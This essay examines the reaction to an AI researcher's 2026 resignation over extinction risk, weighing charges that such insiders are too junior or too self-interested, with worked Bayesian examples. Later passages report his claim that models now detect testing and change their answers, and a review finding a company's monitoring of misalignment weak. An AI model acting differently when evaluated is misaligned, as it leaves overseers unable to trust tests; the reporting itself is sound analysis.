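On September 8, 2026, Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that his colleagues sincerely thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

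Coxon's criticism of OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, was that many people there hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to race because otherwise somebody less careful would get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

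The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Others joined in, including Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI and put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

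That evening Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god", Prospect reports. In a later interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, Hinton said that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". On that reading, Hinton uses the 10 percent to express how worried he is, not to report the result of a calculation.

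Senator Bernie Sanders made the most direct appeal to expertise. He told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were warning about AI. A week later, in CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater*, he said, "You listen to the people who know the most, and you act accordingly." But in April, at a panel in the Capitol covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), he had said that these same experts, the people building AI, "acknowledge that they don't understand how it works". Both remarks can be true, since the people who know the most about AI may still know very little about it. If so, their authority can't be the whole reason for believing a forecast.

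Donald Trump responded on September 14. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes his post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump then phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, during a live interview and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

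Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

Trump and Sacks questioned Coxon's motives, not Coxon's understanding of AI. In 2017 Brooks had dismissed warnings about AI because the people giving them didn't build it. By September 2026 the prominent people giving warnings were AI developers, and critics were questioning their motives instead.

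### "Junior" or three years at two laboratories

Some critics still tried to show that Coxon wasn't much of an insider. Prospect called him a "junior researcher", and others called him entry-level. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, said the "entry-level" label was absurd because Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years before joining Anthropic. Marcus also objected to people who lied about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

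Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, but a critic who mentions this and leaves out OpenAI gives the wrong impression.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Jacob Coxon won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and tried trading commodities. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher". The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that reports describe him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and that he co-authored interpretability research.

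So Coxon knew how developers design and train LLMs, and he had studied what happens inside them. Hardly anyone outside a few companies could meet the knowledge requirement as well as he did, but he still faced an objection to his credibility.

Seniority matters for some claims. Someone who trains models knows what colleagues say informally, but may not know what the board has decided. Coxon wrote about what executives privately fear, and public agreement from Hubinger, who is much more senior, made his account more credible.

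Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He was worried about where the pressure to compete would lead. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). That prediction is sensible, but someone who had never worked at an AI company could have made it.

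### What Coxon was in a position to know

According to Marcus, Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies believe, having worked there for three years, but the part of his warning about how AI would kill everybody is outside his expertise.

Coxon's claim about what AI company employees believe was unusually easy to check, and people checked it within days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who gave warnings over 72 hours, most of them still working at AI companies. Their warnings show that Coxon didn't make the belief up, but nine volunteers can't show how common it is among thousands of employees, and Marcus presumes that it isn't universal.

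He did much worse on the second part. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball complains that the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more, because Ball could have told the same story without any "inside knowledge". Coxon told CBS News that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would be "smart enough to kill us". Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with Stockfish, and it's no stronger or weaker when it comes from somebody who has trained GPT-4o.

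Coxon also made a claim that falls between Marcus's two categories and received much less attention than the warnings about the end of the world. He said that models now detect when someone is testing them and adjust their responses accordingly, and that he now saw this routinely in his work. This is first-hand evidence about how models behave, and it bears on whether companies can rely on their tests.

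Although Coxon was an insider, his speciality, pretraining, was only indirectly related to the disputed question of what goals training produces. DePue said that Coxon was "building the brain", while other people trained it to behave. Coxon had moved to safety research only a week before he resigned.

Sanders argued that we should act because the people building AI believe it could kill us and they know the most about it. Their belief is some evidence of danger, but its strength depends on whether they have observed warning signs in their own systems or have only read about the risks.

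Coxon came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, years before he trained a model, and Hindustan Times reports that the book helped to crystallise his fear of rogue AI. His time at OpenAI therefore can't have been the original source of his worry, though it seems to have changed how urgent he thought the problem was. He had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one were needed, and a friend who argued that pretraining might be dangerous had failed to persuade him to give it up. AI then advanced in mathematics much faster than he expected.

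### Whether the industry makes people less reliable

Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. He argues that people inside the industry have an exaggerated idea of what AI can do, which makes them poor judges of both its dangers and its benefits. He says Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". He also mentions Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who dismayed people who develop drugs by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

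If Ball is right, AI specialists should regularly overestimate AI. Hinton did when he told hospitals to stop training radiologists, but the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated the models. That doesn't entirely refute Ball, since not all of these specialists worked at AI companies, and a person can underestimate models' test scores while overestimating how quickly the models will change medicine or warfare.

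The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, quoted in Salon, says the industry has become "a mix of cults" and that its true believers resemble a preacher announcing the end times. To answer her, Hubinger would have to show how he arrived at 10 percent. Proof of his sincerity would not be enough, because preachers are usually sincere too.

Emily Bender objects to the news coverage. She says that people in the industry are too readily believed, whether they promise paradise or predict doom, while journalists ignore their critics or label them sceptics. "We need many different kinds of expertise," she says, to counter the power of the technology companies. This would be a fair criticism even if Coxon turned out to be right. A programme about human extinction could invite an epidemiologist and someone who has run safety checks at a nuclear plant to assess his argument.

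Some critics went further and dismissed the warnings without considering them. Talking Points Memo noticed left-leaning critics of AI responding that the companies were just trying to scare people. The writer shares their distrust of the industry and has little respect for its probability estimates, but thought this response fit too easily with what the critics already assumed.

### Doom as a sales pitch

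"Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun said in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their own products sound powerful. He was talking mainly about warnings of mass unemployment, though he also complained that some high school students were depressed after reading that AI would cause human extinction (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*).

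Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that even warnings of extinction help sell AI. He says that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails.

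The Los Angeles Times calls this "doom-bragging". It reports that a leaked draft of the document for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". The columnist suggests that the warning might be a boast, a distraction from the company's losses, or simply prudence. The last explanation deserves more weight than the column gives it. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a document, so lawyers usually include every risk they can think of. It would have been very odd to leave out a danger that the chief executive talks about in public.

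The warnings didn't scare investors away. In November, ten weeks after Coxon's posts, Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in the largest offering ever. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody says AI will kill us all. The timing is consistent with that, but Anthropic's technology had also been improving quickly, and investors might have paid as much or more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

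The sales theory explains insiders' warnings about AI's power better than their admissions that their companies don't yet know how to control it. Hubinger's statement that AI could kill everyone might help to sell Claude, but it's hard to see how his statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one would attract customers.

Serazio writes that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that they help to sell the technology whether or not anyone intends them to. He doesn't claim that the danger is invented, and neither of his points is evidence about how large the risk is.

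### What a warning costs the person who gives it

One answer to the charge of self-interest is that resigning costs money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four months, giving up shares in a company whose value was rising very fast.

But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. In November the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford whether this undermined his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when Reich pressed him on why he didn't take the moral high ground, Coxon said he would give the money away if he thought it would change anything. People on social media mocked him. A few days later he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private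 giants* (2026).

It isn't clear which way those shares should have influenced him. His warning would raise their value if talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable, but lower it if such talk leads to a ban on stronger models, which is what he wants. Giving the money to AI safety organisations doesn't protect him from the charge of self-interest, since anyone who believes in the Doomer Industrial Complex will say he is now funding it.

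A warning that costs something is better evidence than a free one, though only up to a point. Take some invented numbers for a company with 1,000 employees. Suppose that 12 of them would talk about doom just to push up the share price, whether or not there is any danger. If the danger is real, another 28 are sincerely worried. If it isn't, 8 are sincerely worried but mistaken. When warnings are free, a randomly chosen employee is twice as likely to give one if the danger is real:

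(28 + 12) / (8 + 12) = 2

Now suppose that anyone who gives a warning has to give up a fortune, so that the 12 keep quiet and all the sincere people still speak:

28 / 8 = 3.5

A reader who initially put the probability of danger at 10 percent would raise it to about 18 percent if this employee gave up nothing to issue the warning, and to 28 percent if the warning required a sacrifice. The sacrifice filters out people who warn for financial gain, but not people who are sincerely mistaken.

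But news outlets report on the employee who quits rather than one chosen at random. In this example, at least 8 people would quit and give a warning even if there were no danger, so a reader learns nothing from hearing that one person has done so. Knowing whether the number was closer to 8 or 28 would be far more useful. The twelve departures on El Observador's list took place over more than five years at two companies that now employ thousands of people, and some of those who left objected to other things, such as a contract with the Pentagon.

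"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, is better evidence on this point. It came six weeks before Coxon resigned, so the excitement that followed the resignation cannot explain the number of signatures. That number also makes it hard to argue that only a few disgruntled people are worried. But signing a letter with more than a thousand colleagues requires much less sacrifice than resigning. The signatories asked the government to support tools for slowing AI development, which a person might want without believing that extinction is at all likely.

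Promising to sacrifice equity is easier than doing it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and was among those who backed Coxon, wrote that he was willing to make his equity worthless. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company had sold its shares to the public.

### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

Executives have more to gain than researchers, and their proposals are easier to examine than their feelings. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

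Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for instance through rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. This does happen. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them and one with revenue of $40 million would spend 50%, so the larger, established company might be glad to pay.

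Readers can judge the charge by the details of the law. If the law exempts small developers, it does less to protect Anthropic from them. If it lets companies choose their own evaluators, Sacks has a stronger case. A market leader would have little selfish reason to ask for the waiting period, because it would mostly hold back whichever company had the strongest model. But a company that expected its rivals to overtake it might be happy to slow everyone down.

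Trump had made nearly the opposite accusation. In September he asked, suspiciously, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A law that would bankrupt Anthropic could not also protect its profits. And if the rules really would ruin the companies, their leaders were speaking against their own interests, which is usually a reason to believe people.

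Even if Sacks is right about Amodei's motives, that doesn't mean AI is safe. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require people to install them, but the risk of fire is still real.

### Too ignorant or too interested

Together, these objections apply to anyone who wants to give a warning. Critics can dismiss people who have never built a model as ignorant, and people who have built one as self-interested, since they probably work or used to work for a company with something to sell and may still own shares in it.

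The charge of self-interest is weakest against Hinton, who helped invent the technology, left Google in 2023 and is a retired professor of 78. Ball objects to him on other grounds, saying that his claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands". That is a reason to be careful with what Hinton says about consciousness, but it has much less to do with whether AI is dangerous.

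Few critics use both halves of the double bind. Brooks asked to hear from people who work in AI, and Ball never did. It would be unfair to accuse either of changing standards because the other wanted something different. LeCun comes closer to using both. He said in 2023 that the people who are terrified of AI rarely build it, and in 2026 that we shouldn't listen to the chief executives of companies that do. He could reply that running a company isn't the same as building models, and that he was mostly talking about jobs.

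A reader who accepts both objections in full, however, has adopted a rule that rejects every warning. Such a rule can't tell the reader anything about the risk. In Bayes' terms, what matters is how much more likely the rule is to reject a warning when there is no danger than when there is:

P(rejects the warning | danger) / P(rejects the warning | no danger) = 1 / 1 = 1

Multiplying the odds by one leaves them unchanged, so somebody who thought the risk was 10 percent before hearing Coxon should still think so after dismissing him. People often treat a discredited warning as evidence that the risk is lower, but if the rule would have discredited any warning, the dismissal is not evidence either way.

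It makes more sense to discount each statement by how much the speaker gains if people believe it. By that standard, Amodei's descriptions of how powerful AI will become need support from someone else, while Hubinger's admission about the missing plan needs less outside support.

The same standard applies to people who offer reassurance. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. His company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. The New Republic reports that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects. LeCun was running AI research at Meta when he told TIME that people who called AI unsafe were naive. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong, but a reader who dismisses Coxon because of his OpenAI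 shares can't consistently take Huang's word that Coxon is mistaken.

Outsiders who live on AI safety grants also have an interest, because their funding depends on people being worried. Marcus thinks doomers have raised close to a billion dollars. Excluding everyone with money, a job or a reputation at stake would leave people who have never thought much about the subject.

### Evidence that the companies don't publish

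Brooks and Sanders both assumed that insiders are worth hearing because they understand the technology. A simpler reason may be that insiders can see things the public can't.

In October 2026 METR, which evaluates risks from AI, published a review of one part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how the company had trained the models. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

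This doesn't contradict Hubinger, whose estimate covers the next ten years. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it could rise as they improve.

METR had also seen examples that do not appear in the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Recognising weak monitoring takes some technical knowledge and a fair idea of what good monitoring looks like, but it doesn't require knowing what any of the neurons in Claude do. A less expert reader who had seen the examples would have had better grounds for concern than an expert on transformers who had read only the published material, which could easily have left too favourable an impression.

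METR has interests of its own, even with this access. It needs companies' cooperation to see such material, and in late August it hired Joe Benton from Anthropic's safety team, who has warned that people may not survive the race to build AI. A sceptic could suspect METR of going easy on Anthropic, or of sharing the fears of the people it hires. The review doesn't fit either suspicion very well, because METR agreed that the present risk was low but criticised the company's case for saying so.

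Other people aren't allowed to see the examples, so for now they have to take METR's word for how weak the monitoring was. A second evaluator with the same access and different funders would help, particularly if it included somebody who thought the worry was overblown. Employees could also help by describing what they have seen. The two people at OpenAI who told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests reported something that others could investigate and fix. Coxon's posts reached far more people, but he had no such failure at Anthropic to report.
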